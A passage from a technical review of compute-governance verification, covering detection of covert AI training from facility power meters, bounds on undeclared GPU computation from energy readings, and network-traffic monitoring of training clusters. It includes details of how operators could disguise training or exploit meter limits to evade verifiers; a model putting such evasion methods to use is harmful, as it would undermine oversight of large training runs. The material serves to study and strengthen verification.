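
Suppose a path moves by one frequency 18 times and has an average contrast of 2, which means the cycle is about seven times as strong as the median. Its score is (36 × 2 − 18) ÷ 36 = 1.5, well above the threshold of about 0.91. Random noise may have a high contrast in one frame, but the next peak is usually at a distant frequency, and the penalty for jumping there cancels the gain.

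At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, the tracker detected every simulated run when the typical drift in cycle frequency was 0.4 hertz or less, and 96% of runs at the largest drift tested, 1.5 hertz. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs with no drift, 59% with a drift of 0.1 hertz, and 23% with 0.4 hertz. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a permitted facility would set off about three false alarms daily if the verifier treated each window separately.

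### How fast the meter has to be

Those results assume a meter that takes 20 instantaneous readings a second. Many meters are slower, and many report an average over some period, which can wipe out the signal. If the meter averages over τ seconds, a cycle that repeats f times a second keeps this fraction of its original swing:

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

For a 0.9 hertz cycle averaged over one second, the fraction is sin(0.9π) ÷ (0.9π) = 0.309 ÷ 2.827, or 0.11, so a 10 megawatt swing would appear as 1.1 megawatts. The swing shrinks because one second covers nearly a whole cycle, so each reading averages almost the same mixture of high and low power. At exactly 1 hertz, the swing would disappear completely. Slower fluctuations shrink much less, and one of 0.3 hertz keeps 86% of its size. Averaging therefore shrinks the training cycle but leaves much of the background noise.

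The table shows how averaging affects a 0.9 hertz cycle and gives the tracker's detection rate for simulated runs with various cycle lengths.

| Averaging time | Share of a 0.9 Hz swing that remains | Training runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | About 100% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70% | 94% |
| 1 second | 11% | 32% |
| 15 minutes | 0.04% at most | Not tested |

The last row represents a billing meter that reports one average every 15 minutes. A 0.9-hertz swing completes exactly 810 cycles in that time, so it would cancel out of the average. At a slightly different frequency, at most 4 kilowatts of a 10-megawatt swing would remain. Such a meter can show that a building used a lot of energy, but not that its power use had a one-second rhythm. Collecting readings for longer would not help, because the averaging has already removed the information.

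How often the meter takes readings matters separately from the averaging. The tracker worked almost perfectly with two instantaneous readings a second, detected 33% of runs with one reading a second, and did no better than chance with one every two seconds, the rate of Microsoft's row meters.

Two readings a second is a slightly surprising minimum, because it should capture only cycles slower than 1 hertz. At that rate, a faster cycle appears at a false, lower frequency, much as a wheel in a film can seem to turn slowly. A 1.2 hertz cycle, for example, appears at 0.8 hertz, and the tracker finds it there. Many instruments filter out fast signals to prevent this effect. A meter with a sharp filter of this kind would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the full search range.

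### Disguised training over a full day

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight general kinds of disguise at various strengths, 46 combinations in all. The tracker detected at least 95% of five-minute windows in 43 of these combinations. The most effective disguises made the training cycle irregular without leaving the GPUs idle, and the strongest version hid 73% of windows.

A large training run lasts for weeks, though, so a verifier can combine many weak signs. For each window, the researchers calculated p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated windows of permitted work that scored at least as high. A running total starts at 1, each window multiplies it by 1/(2√p), and an alarm goes off when it passes 1,000. A window that outscores all 5,000 multiplies the total by about 35, so two in a row would take it from 1 to past 1,000. A typical window of permitted work has a p near 0.5 and reduces the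 total by about 30%. If the windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm stays below one in 1,000 however long the verifier watches. The method raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of permitted work.

When runs used the strongest disguise, this test caught 44% of them within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Waiting longer would not have caught many more, because 25 of the 26 runs it missed, out of 200, looked so much like permitted work that the test's running total had no tendency to grow.

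In a small experiment, hiding training in this way took 93% more computing to reach the same result, or 81% more after the researchers tuned the settings. At the higher figure, a 90-day run would take almost six months on the same chips. The extra operations could also push the developer over a compute threshold, since a model that would normally take 6 × 10²⁵ operations would take nearly 1.2 × 10²⁶. But the experiment used a model with 30 million parameters, so the increase for a frontier model could be quite different. A state that cared more about secrecy than efficiency might also accept the extra computing.

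### Limits of the simulation

The tracker detects a regular rhythm in the power supply, but training is only one possible source. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads with a similar rhythm, including inference requests that arrived at regular intervals and an ordinary program running in a loop. Three classifiers that used more information than the tracker's score each labelled all five loads as training at least 97% of the time. A better classifier would not solve this, because a verifier with only a power reading cannot distinguish two loads that produce the same reading.

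Some of these false alarms seem likely in practice. The power-management system of the A100 in the laboratory caused an oscillation at 0.31–0.45 hertz. Servers that only process prompts, or that evaluate a model on a large batch of questions, might also work in regular cycles. A verifier could list the known oscillations at each site, but would need access to the hardware to do so. The tracker would also detect permitted training, and its output cannot show whether a run exceeds a legal threshold.

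Some training would have cycles too slow for the tracker, which searches from 0.3 hertz upwards. At 6.2 seconds a batch, Llama 3.1 405B would have a basic cycle of about 0.16 hertz. A strong cycle also produces fluctuations at multiples of its frequency, which the tracker might detect, and the verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. Training in which the machines are not synchronized is a harder problem because it may have no common rhythm. None of the three studies included reinforcement learning, in which a full step can take much longer than a second.

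All the facility results also depend on how realistic the simulated power is. The inference model has the weakest support because Kimpson and colleagues wrote it themselves and did not check it against measurements. They deliberately made it noisy, with typical fluctuations of around 40% of peak power. Microsoft's interactive inference clusters were much steadier, with a largest two-second swing of 9%, so ordinary chatbot traffic might be easier to distinguish from training than the simulation implies. Large batches of inference could be harder to distinguish. *LLM-PowerTrace*, which pairs GPU power readings with details of the fine-tuning or inference job that produced them, could help make the model more realistic, but it would not show how much of the signal is still detectable at a building's meter. Measuring that requires simultaneous readings from the GPUs and the meter during a large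 training run. Kimpson and colleagues plan such a study but do not yet have the equipment.

They also left out energy storage large enough to flatten the load completely. Storage would not slow the training, but the operator would have to pay for the equipment, the energy lost in each cycle and the wear from charging about once a second. A second meter between the storage and the GPUs would still record the swings. A meter on the storage would record them too, because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training to keep the supply flat. If the storage is inside the racks, the meter has to go there too, and the verifier loses the convenience of a single meter on the building's supply.

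## Theoretical limits on inferring computation from power

An external meter can help a verifier recognise training, but a compute threshold depends on how many operations the chips performed. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, a preprint from November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues ask how tightly a power reading limits that number. They favour the verifier by assuming that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran. They then ask how much undeclared work could also have run without making the energy use look too high.

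Even with a perfect meter, power is weak evidence of how much computation took place. For an NVIDIA A100, the amount of computation inferred from power lies between 41% and 116% of the maximum the GPU could have done in the period.

### Why one reading fits many amounts of work

The analysis starts from a simple model of a chip's power:

P(t) = r(t)F(t) + P₀(t)

Here P is the power the machine draws at time t, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy each operation takes. P₀ is overhead, the power used for everything except arithmetic, such as cooling and current leaking through the circuits. The verifier sees only P.

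Suppose that 200 watts of a chip's measured power goes to arithmetic. The chip could be doing 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 1 picojoule (10⁻¹² joules) each, or half as many at 2 picojoules each. The power reading is the same in both cases, so a more accurate meter would not help.

The energy per operation varies because a chip spends energy mainly when its transistors switch. The standard formula for switching power is αCV²f, where C is the electrical capacitance of the circuits, α is the share of it that switches in each clock cycle, V is the voltage and f is the number of cycles per second. If the chip completes N operations per cycle, then f = F/N, and dividing the switching power by F gives:

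r = αCV²/N

The clock speed drops out of the formula, but it still matters indirectly, because a chip needs a higher voltage to run faster.

Kimpson and colleagues measured how energy per operation varies by running the same matrix multiplication on an A100 in 60 configurations. These combined five number formats, two ways of using memory and six kinds of input values. The energy ranged from 0.786 picojoules per operation, for 8-bit integers that were all zero, to 19.5 picojoules, for 32-bit numbers that made the circuits switch frequently. The table shows how much each factor contributed with the others held fixed.

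| Cause of variation | Highest energy per operation, as a multiple of the lowest |
|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 |
| Input values | 1.88 |
| Data movement | 1.04 |
| Voltage | About 1.5 (an estimate, not a measurement) |

Number format matters most because wider numbers need larger circuits. Input values also affect power because circuits switch little when their inputs stay the same from one cycle to the next. An earlier study of the A100, *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022), measured a similar effect in multiplications of large matrices of 64-bit numbers. The GPU drew about 239 watts when all the elements of each matrix were the same and 398 watts when they were random. It also ran slightly slower on the random numbers, so each operation took about 74% more energy.

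A matrix filled with a single value is not a realistic workload. In the A100 tests by Kimpson and colleagues, matrices with values resembling those in a real model used about as much energy as the most demanding matrices. Most ordinary work would therefore fall near the top of this energy range, but a verifier with only a power meter cannot confirm that a particular job fell there.

The small effect of data movement is specific to large matrix multiplications, which use each number many times after fetching it. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses estimates of 0.52 picojoules for a 16-bit operation on an H100-class chip and 11.68 picojoules for each bit fetched from the chip's main memory. At those rates, fetching one 16-bit weight takes 187 picojoules. A model generating text for a single user does only two operations with each weight it fetches, a multiplication and an addition, so each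 operation uses about 94 picojoules, including its share of the fetch. If 128 users share the fetch, the energy per operation falls to about 1.25 picojoules. A verifier who did not know how many requests the model was handling at once would face much more uncertainty than the A100 measurements suggest.

Power limits make the readings even less informative. Many GPUs doing heavy matrix arithmetic run at their maximum permitted power and adjust their clock speed to stay there. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo et al., 2026) compared two programs for the same multiplication on an NVIDIA B200 with a 1,000-watt limit. The paper's own program moved less data, used 5.6% less energy and ran about 5% faster. Even with no attempt to hide anything, a meter would have shown roughly 1,000 watts for both programs, although one was doing about 5% more operations per second.

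Liu and colleagues also show how much the missing details improve the estimates. When they assumed that every operation used the same energy, their predictions of the B200's energy use were off by 5.9% on average and 25% at worst. Using counts of each program's operations and data transfers reduced the average error to 0.69%. However, those counts came from the GPU's own performance counters, so a verifier would again have to trust readings from the monitored chip. The 5.9% figure also comes from well-optimised programs run by cooperative researchers, and the error could be much larger for an operator with something to hide.

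### Deriving the bound

Kimpson and colleagues turn this uncertainty into a bound called β, the largest amount of undeclared work that the verifier cannot exclude, as a share of the machine's capacity. Capacity here means the number of operations the machine could do in the period if it ran at its published peak speed in the declared number format. The derivation uses these quantities:

- D and U are the numbers of declared and undeclared operations.
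- T is the length of the period, R is the peak rate in the declared format, and M = RT is the capacity.
- h = D/M is the share of the capacity that the declared work uses.
- r₁ and r₂ are the lowest and highest plausible energy per declared operation.
- q is the lowest plausible energy per undeclared operation.
- ΔP₀ is the gap between the lowest and highest plausible overhead power.

Energy sets one limit. The declared work could have used as much as r₂D, plus the highest overhead, so the verifier has grounds for suspicion only if the measured total is higher than that. But the declared work may have used only r₁D, with the overhead at its lowest. The difference between the two totals is energy that the verifier cannot attribute to anything in particular. Since each undeclared operation takes at least q, that energy could cover no more than:

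U ≤ [(r₂ − r₁)D + ΔP₀T] ÷ q

Dividing by M gives the limit as a share of capacity:

U/M ≤ s·h + b, where s = (r₂ − r₁)/q and b = ΔP₀/(qR)

The term s·h comes from uncertainty about the declared work and grows with the amount declared. The term b comes from uncertainty about overhead and is present even when the operator declares no work.

The other limit is time. Declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h for anything else. If the undeclared work uses a number format in which the chip's peak rate is γ times higher, then:

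U/M ≤ (1 − h)γ

Both limits apply, so β(h) is the smaller of s·h + b and (1 − h)γ. As the amount of declared work grows, the energy limit rises and the time limit falls. A nearly idle machine has plenty of spare time, but there is little declared energy use to be uncertain about. A machine fully occupied with declared work has no time for anything else. The uncertainty is greatest where the two limits are equal:

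s·h + b = (1 − h)γ

Solving for h and substituting it back gives:

h* = (γ − b)/(s + γ)

β* = γ(s + b)/(s + γ)

This holds as long as b is smaller than γ, which is true in all the cases below. β* can be greater than 1 because it measures undeclared operations relative to the chip's capacity in the declared format, and the chip may run faster in another format.

### The bound for one A100

In the main case, the declared work uses 16-bit numbers. Kimpson and colleagues found that each operation took 1.10–2.19 picojoules, depending on the input values and memory use. They assume the verifier can confirm the number format by some other means, so even this case requires more than a power meter.

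To estimate the overhead, they took 25 power readings with the GPU idle in various states. The lowest was 62.9 watts, from a cold GPU with no program loaded, and the highest was 96.2 watts, just after heavy work. They allowed for a 5% meter error at each end, which widened the gap between them to 41.2 watts.

They measured how much energy undeclared work uses by adding more and more 8-bit operations to a 10-second period and seeing how much the total energy rose. Each extra operation took about 0.53 picojoules, and they used 0.51 to be cautious. Dividing the total energy by the number of operations would have given a higher figure, because the total includes energy that the GPU uses even without those operations.

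The A100's published peak is 312 × 10¹² operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that for 8-bit integers, so γ is 2. The bound follows from these figures:

s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 10⁻¹² × 312 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.26

β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

The peak comes when declared work uses about 42% of capacity. Over an hour, the GPU could do 1.12 × 10¹⁸ operations, of which 4.7 × 10¹⁷ would be declared. The uncertainty about the energy used by the declared operations is 0.51 megajoules, and the overhead adds 0.15 megajoules. At 0.51 picojoules an operation, the total of 0.66 megajoules would be enough for 1.3 × 10¹⁸ undeclared operations, or 116% of capacity.

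A utilisation of 42% is within the range that Pedersen and colleagues consider healthy for training. But the formula counts the other 58% of the time as free, whereas a GPU in a real training run spends much of it waiting for data or for other GPUs. The published peak speeds are also higher than programs reach in practice. When Kimpson and colleagues replaced them with the speeds their own programs reached, β* fell from 1.16 to 0.91.

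Other chips will have different values of γ. *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels* (2026) reports that 8-bit integer operations run as fast as 8-bit floating-point operations on NVIDIA's H200 and B200, but only about one-thirtieth as fast on the B300. Undeclared 8-bit integer work would therefore be very slow on a B300, though a verifier would still have to consider the faster 8-bit floating-point format. If the other A100 figures stayed the same, β* could not exceed s + b, or about 2.4, for any value of γ.

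### Two runs with the same energy

The formula combines the lowest energy use for declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest energy use for undeclared work, and a real GPU may be unable to achieve all three at once. To find out how much of the uncertainty was real, Kimpson and colleagues made pairs of 10-second runs on another A100. Both runs in a pair did the same declared work. In one run, that work took more energy and the GPU did nothing else. In the other, it took less, and undeclared operations used the difference in energy.

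In one pair, the two runs used 1,291 and 1,279 joules, a difference of less than 1%, although the lower-energy run also did undeclared work equal to 19% of capacity. The largest amount of undeclared work that passed the energy test was 41% of capacity, in a run where declared work used 21.6%. That is a little over half of the 72% bound the formula gives for that level of declared work.

Part of the gap arose because the declared work in the higher-energy run took 1.84 picojoules per operation, not the formula's maximum of 2.19, so undeclared operations had less energy to make up. Each undeclared operation also took 0.54 picojoules, slightly more than the formula's 0.51. The programs also ran slower than the published peaks, so the combined work no longer fitted into 10 seconds once declared work used more than about 24% of capacity. Faster programs might have got closer to the bound. The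 true maximum for an A100 under these conditions is therefore at least 0.41 and at most 1.16.

The 0.41 applies to a verifier who checks only the total energy. The run without undeclared work finished early and then sat idle, while the other kept the GPU busy for longer, so readings taken throughout the 10 seconds might have distinguished them. Kimpson and colleagues use only total energy in their formula because they let r and P₀ vary freely from moment to moment. They acknowledge that r and P₀ are more constrained on real hardware, and think a verifier could probably learn more from the full power trace.

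### What extra information is worth

A verifier with more information can narrow the ranges in the formula. The table shows how the bound would fall for a cluster that could perform 10²⁶ operations over a given period, if every GPU behaved like the ones in the tests. Performing that many operations in 90 days would take about 41,000 A100s running at their 16-bit peak. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

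| What the verifier knows or assumes | β* | Undeclared operations not excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Energy per operation of the declared work | 0.34 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Undeclared work costs as much as tested language-model layers | 0.071 | 7.1 × 10²⁴ |
| No GPU was ever cold or without a program loaded | 0.059 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |

The fall in β* from 1.16 to 0.34 is the only one in the table that comes from learning about the operator's work. The verifier would rerun the declared work on its own GPUs and measure the energy used. This would replace the range of 1.10–2.19 picojoules with a single figure plus a small margin, which Kimpson and colleagues assume is 0.05 picojoules. Measurements on four A100s of the same model agreed to within 2–3%, which supports a margin of about that size for identical hardware. The margin might be larger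 if the verifier had to use a different kind of GPU. With a margin of 0.2 picojoules, β* would be about 0.54.

Rerunning the work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's GPUs, because voltage changes with clock speed. Otherwise, β* stays close to 1. The chip could report its clock speed in a form the verifier can trust, the site could fix the clock speed, or an antenna beside the rack might detect it. None of these methods is ready to use, so a verifier of this hypothetical cluster could not yet rule out about 10²⁶ undeclared operations.

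The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on an assumption about what the operator would want to hide. The 0.51-picojoule floor came from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing of value. For a more realistic example, Kimpson and colleagues ran a layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, on real text using mostly 8-bit arithmetic. This took at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times the floor, so the same unexplained energy would account for about a fifth as many operations. They tested two versions of one layer and do not claim that all useful work needs this much energy. They ran the layer forwards, as in inference, so the test does not measure the energy used by a training step.

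The last row excludes the cold GPU from the range of possible overheads, since a GPU that has been working throughout the period cannot be cold. This shrinks the gap in overhead from 41.2 to 31.3 watts, but overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining bound. If a trusted sensor at the site measured overhead directly, β* would fall to 0.030, or 3 × 10²⁴ operations for the cluster.

Kimpson and colleagues also consider a verifier who assumes that undeclared work would use 16-bit numbers, reasoning that a developer could not pre-train a frontier model in 8-bit integers. This assumption lowers β* from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 if the verifier has also measured how much energy the declared work uses. It is reasonable for an A100 but would be harder to defend for newer GPUs, which can train models using 8-bit floating-point numbers.

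These differences could decide whether a power reading is useful for checking a limit. Suppose the operator of the imaginary cluster declares 4.2 × 10²⁵ operations and the limit is 10²⁶. With only total energy and the number format, the verifier cannot rule out a true total as high as about 1.6 × 10²⁶. If it also knew the energy per declared operation, it could rule out any total above 7.2 × 10²⁵, which is under the limit. With all the conditions in the table, it could rule out any total above 4.7 × 10²⁵.

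### From one GPU to a cluster

Kimpson and colleagues do not offer a formula for a whole facility. In the simplest case, where all the GPUs are identical and all the declared work uses one number format, a verifier could add up the energy and time limits for the individual GPUs. The cluster would then have the same β as a single GPU at the cluster's average utilisation, as the illustration above assumes. Real clusters may mix formats and types of GPU, and the operator decides how to divide the declared work among them. It remains an open question how to calculate a tight bound for such a cluster.

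A meter on a building's supply would also record cooling, power conversion and other equipment, whose energy use is uncertain too. On the strictest assumptions in the table, each additional 10 watts of uncertainty per GPU would raise β* by about 0.013. For the imaginary cluster, 10 more watts of uncertainty per GPU would raise the undeclared work the verifier cannot exclude from 5.9 × 10²⁴ to 7.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

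The measurements are limited to one GPU model, the A100, and the energy readings came from its built-in counter, not an external meter. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for that counter on the A100, so the 5% error allowance is based on much older GPUs. The researchers also lacked permission to set the clock speed, though it stayed within 3% of a central value while they measured the energy per declared operation.

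An operator could run the chip at a lower speed and voltage, so the true range of energy per operation may be wider than the measured range. For example, if a lower voltage reduced the minimum energy of declared work from 1.10 to 0.73 picojoules per operation and nothing else changed, β* would rise from 1.16 to about 1.28. Therefore, 1.16 is not a firm upper limit, even for an A100, although the formula makes worst-case assumptions.

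All of these figures also assume that the declared work took place. If it did not, the time and energy set aside for it could have gone to other work, and the bound would no longer apply. The verifier cannot confirm this with a power meter, so it would need another check, such as repeating part of the work or asking for a cryptographic proof of it.

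## Evidence from network measurements

Network measurements can show which chips are working together, because chips that train one model have to exchange data throughout the run. A power meter shows only how hard the chips are working. A provider can measure network traffic without reading the data, although some of the heaviest traffic never reaches equipment the provider controls.

### Where a provider can measure

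Network traffic can be measured on an AI cluster's two internal networks and at its boundary, where traffic enters or leaves the cluster. One internal network consists of direct links, such as NVLink, between chips in the same server or in a tightly connected group of servers. The other network runs between servers. *InfiniteHBD* (2025) gives speeds of terabits a second for the direct links and hundreds of gigabits a second per GPU for the network between servers.

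| Place | What the provider can record | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Links between chips in a server | Volume, if it can read the GPUs' own counters | All of this traffic, if it has only the network switches |
| Links between servers | Start, duration, size, sender and receiver of each flow | Contents, if encrypted, and exchanges inside a server |
| Cluster boundary | Volume, timing, packet sizes and outside addresses | Contents, if encrypted |

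*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that providers of training platforms commonly have their switches copy parts of passing packets to a separate server, which adds almost no work for the GPUs. Encryption would not hide the size, timing or destination of a flow (a stream of data from one address to another), since the switches need the address to deliver it.

The provider runs this network even in a bare-metal rental, where the customer may control the GPU counters. However, the network's switches don't record traffic on the direct links between GPUs, and the amount they miss could grow. *InfiniteHBD* proposes using optical switching to extend these links across a whole data centre, and any traffic that moved onto them would bypass the switches.

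### What each way of splitting a model sends

Developers usually split a large model across chips using several methods at once. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the traffic each method causes.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. At the end of a training step, the groups average their gradients so that every copy receives the same update. There is one gradient value per parameter, so the amount to be averaged is M = P × s, where P is the number of parameters and s is the number of bytes per value. In a common method called ring all-reduce, the participants pass pieces of the gradients around a circle, and each of the p participants sends:

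2 × (p − 1)/p × M

For a model with 128 million parameters and 2-byte gradients, M is 256 megabytes. With eight GPUs, each sends 448 megabytes per step.

Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips. Each chip passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next, and gradients return the other way during the backward pass. The size of each transfer is the number of tokens, times the length of the vector that represents each token, times the bytes per number.

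Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications inside a layer across chips. The chips typically combine their partial results four times per layer in each training step, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, and each exchange is as large as a pipeline transfer. In one of Avesani and colleagues' examples, an exchange occurs every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass. Developers therefore tend to keep this traffic inside a server, where the switches cannot record it.

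Mixture-of-experts models add a less regular kind of traffic. They send each token to a few specialised parts of the model, which may be on different chips. The volume of this traffic depends on where the tokens go, so it changes over time (*An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters*, 2026).

### Bytes per step for a 405-billion-parameter model

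Scher and Thiergart estimate the gradient traffic for Llama 3.1 405B. They assume 2-byte gradients, groups of 128 H100s that each hold a copy of the model, and 6.2 seconds per step:

405 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes

Each group has to send at least that much and receive the same amount, an average of about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. Ring all-reduce needs nearly twice as much. The 16,384 GPUs that Jiang and colleagues give for this model would form 128 groups. Each group would send 1,607 gigabytes per step, for a cluster total of about 206 terabytes.

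Divided evenly, that is 12.6 gigabytes per GPU, which a 400-gigabit-per-second link could carry in about a quarter of a second. Even in a run of this size, gradient traffic could leave the links between servers idle for most of each step.

The table compares the kinds of traffic for one group of 128 GPUs. Scher and Thiergart calculate the figures for gradients and text. The other two come from applying Avesani and colleagues' formulas to the same model, with 131,072 tokens per group in each step and vectors of 16,384 numbers.

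| What the chips exchange | Data per step |
|---|---|
| Gradients between groups, at minimum | 810 GB out and 810 GB in |
| Partial results within each layer (tensor parallelism) | 17 GB per layer |
| Activations and their gradients at one pipeline boundary | 4.3 GB forward and 4.3 GB back |
| Text to train on | 278 KB in |

Over 100 layers, tensor parallelism would combine 1,700 gigabytes of partial results, about twice the size of the gradients. A provider that recorded only the traffic between servers could miss all of these results.

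### Why the contrast with inference can narrow

For inference, Scher and Thiergart start from a reported speed of about 5,000 prompt tokens a second on 16 GPUs and scale it up to 128 GPUs. Each token needs at most 17 bits, because the model's vocabulary has 128,000 entries. The 128 GPUs would then receive about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less than the gradient traffic in training. A real service also sends formatting and encryption data, but even if this increased the traffic a hundredfold, it would still be roughly 15,000 times less than in training. Images and video would narrow the gap further.

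However, this comparison sets traffic inside a training cluster against traffic at the edge of an inference system. Large models also produce traffic between servers when they answer users. Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on a server with eight H100s at 16-bit precision, so a provider has to compress it or spread it over more chips. Suppose two such servers each hold half of the layers and process 5,000 tokens a second. The traffic between them would be:

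5,000 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 164 megabytes a second

In training, the same 16 GPUs would account for about 16 gigabytes a second of gradient traffic. That is still 100 times the inference traffic, but the ratio is far below 1.5 million. It could be even smaller for a mixture-of-experts model spread over many servers. Scher and Thiergart found little public data about large inference clusters, so it is hard to say how often training and inference traffic levels would overlap in practice.

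The direction and timing of traffic might help distinguish training from inference when its volume does not. Inference has no backward pass, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that a site could allow data to flow only from early layers to later ones. They think this would need custom equipment and are unsure how easily an operator could get around it. The restriction would also not suit mixture-of-experts models, in which results have to come back from the experts. Loading a model onto an inference server moves as much data as one exchange of gradients, but it happens only occasionally, while gradient exchanges happen every few seconds. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the trainer repeatedly sends new weights to machines that otherwise seem to be doing inference.

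### Measurements from working clusters

Published measurements support the basic description of training traffic. @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*, a summary of Alibaba's network for training language models, reports that each training server produces a few periodic bursts of about 400 gigabits a second, whereas ordinary cloud computing produces millions of small flows, typically below 10 gigabits a second. Avesani and colleagues cite a similar description from Meta, whose training traffic is repetitive, uses few connections and switches on and off within milliseconds.

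The number of connections is only a rough guide, because engineers can change it. According to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), the software that trained Llama 3 405B opened 16 flows between a pair of GPUs instead of one, to spread the load across the network.

Network traffic within a training step can be very regular. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports measurements from training a model with 145 billion parameters. The software divided each batch into m smaller portions, and each GPU's traffic formed 2m repeating blocks, m in the forward pass and m in the backward pass. For models of this type, the researchers could predict which GPUs would exchange data, and how much, from the model's design and how the developer had split it.

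A provider's ordinary monitoring may not capture this detail. *SAKURAONE* (2026) examines a cluster that one organisation used to develop language models. The cluster's switch counters recorded only the combined traffic of all jobs, so the researchers could not separate it by job. Around the peak of one job, traffic between the switches and servers in half of the cluster ranged from 255 to 627 gigabytes a second within a few seconds, but some of it came from another job on six servers. The cluster's regular readings, taken every 60 seconds, smoothed out such bursts.

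The bursts can be extremely short. *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues, 2024) reports peaks more than 60 times the average rate, measured over 5-millisecond intervals, when a small image classifier was trained on a test network. A slow network meter may miss the timing of the traffic during training, but it still records the total volume. This is an advantage over a slow power meter, and it comes from the byte counter, which adds up everything that passes between readings.

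### Reconstructing jobs from switch records

The most relevant production study is *LLMPrism*, which Jiang and colleagues, some of them at Huawei Cloud, designed to find the causes of slow training. Customers on their platform keep the settings of their jobs private, so the system works from flow records and the provider's own map of the cluster:

1. It puts any two GPUs that exchange data into the same group.
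2. It merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers, to make up for the traffic it cannot see inside them.
3. It finds the longer gaps in traffic that separate training steps.
4. It labels each pair of GPUs. Flows of uniform size suggest pipeline parallelism, and flows of varying size suggest data parallelism.
5. It corrects some labels by logic. If GPU A shares gradients with B, and B with C, then A and C must belong to the same data-parallel group.

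*LLMPrism* identified 19 training jobs across 2,880 GPUs from one minute of records, and Jiang and colleagues confirmed the result with the internal customers who ran the jobs. In five other jobs, each on 1,024 GPUs, it labelled every pair correctly, up from 96% before the final correction. For another 1,024-GPU job, its timeline of the training steps was within 0.3% of the one recorded by the training software.

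With such records, a provider could set an upper bound on compute for each job, not just for each customer or cluster. However, training that stopped and resumed on other machines could still look like two jobs.

The results provide much less evidence about whether network measurements can distinguish training from inference. Jiang and colleagues tested *LLMPrism* on a platform built for training and report no tests with inference. The method's first step would also group GPUs that were serving a large model to users. None of the customers in the tests tried to disguise a job.

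Flow records might even support an estimate of operations. If a group's gradients amount to 810 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, the model has 405 billion parameters. A pipeline transfer of 4.3 gigabytes implies 131,072 tokens, provided that someone knows the length of the vectors. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a step across 128 groups would use:

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 131,072 × 128 ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations

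Jiang and colleagues did not try this. Compressed gradients or a different number format would distort the estimate, and a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. But the number of bytes exchanged is at least tied to the size of the model, unlike a power reading.

### Links too slow for a large training run

A verifier could also use the network to restrict what chips can do, rather than having to classify their work. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of about 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. They suggest a limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second in each direction, slightly more than they estimate text inference needs.

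At that speed, sending Llama's 810 gigabytes of gradients once would take 75 days, compared with 6.2 seconds for a whole training step on the original cluster. Splitting the layers between pods would also be too slow. Even if each token's activations were a vector of only 5,000 numbers, the link could carry activations for 12.5 tokens a second, while the original run processed about 2.6 million.

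Slow network links can show that a pod did not take part in a large conventional training run, because it could not have exchanged data fast enough. Inspectors could check this without seeing any code or knowing what the chips were computing, by examining the cables and installing cameras to make sure nobody changed them. However, slow links do not prove that no large run took place. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a modelling study, finds that newer low-communication methods could make very large runs feasible over ordinary internet connections.

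Scher and Thiergart give rough ratings of how feasible each measure is and how long it would take to develop.

| Measure | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Using limits between servers to separate training from inference | High | Less than 1 year |
| Imposing limits with networking equipment | High | 1–2 years |
| Building limits into new chips, so each has fast links only to a fixed set of others | Medium | 3–5 years |
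| Classifying work from traffic within servers | Medium | Less than 1 year |

They doubt that traffic within servers would distinguish training from inference well, because both benefit from splitting work among nearby chips. The high ratings concern whether the measures could be put in place. Nobody has tested the limits in a working data centre.

The limits would also be inconvenient. Loading Llama onto a pod would take the same 75 days as sending its gradients, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. Some pods might not be able to generate images or video. The verifier would have to look for hidden radio equipment too, because even a connection as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for some distributed training.

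They also warn that the limits could become less useful if developers use most of their computing to generate training data. Reinforcement learning already shifts computing toward this, since a throttled pod could generate answers and send them as text to a trainer elsewhere. A commercial provider could not impose the limits on every customer, because many rent fast links for lawful training. The limits would be easier to apply to machines reserved for inference.

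### What encrypted chatbot traffic gives away

Metadata recorded at the cluster boundary can reveal what people are talking about, even without the contents of their messages. This weakens one argument for network monitoring, which is that it protects privacy because the provider records only metadata, such as the size and timing of messages.

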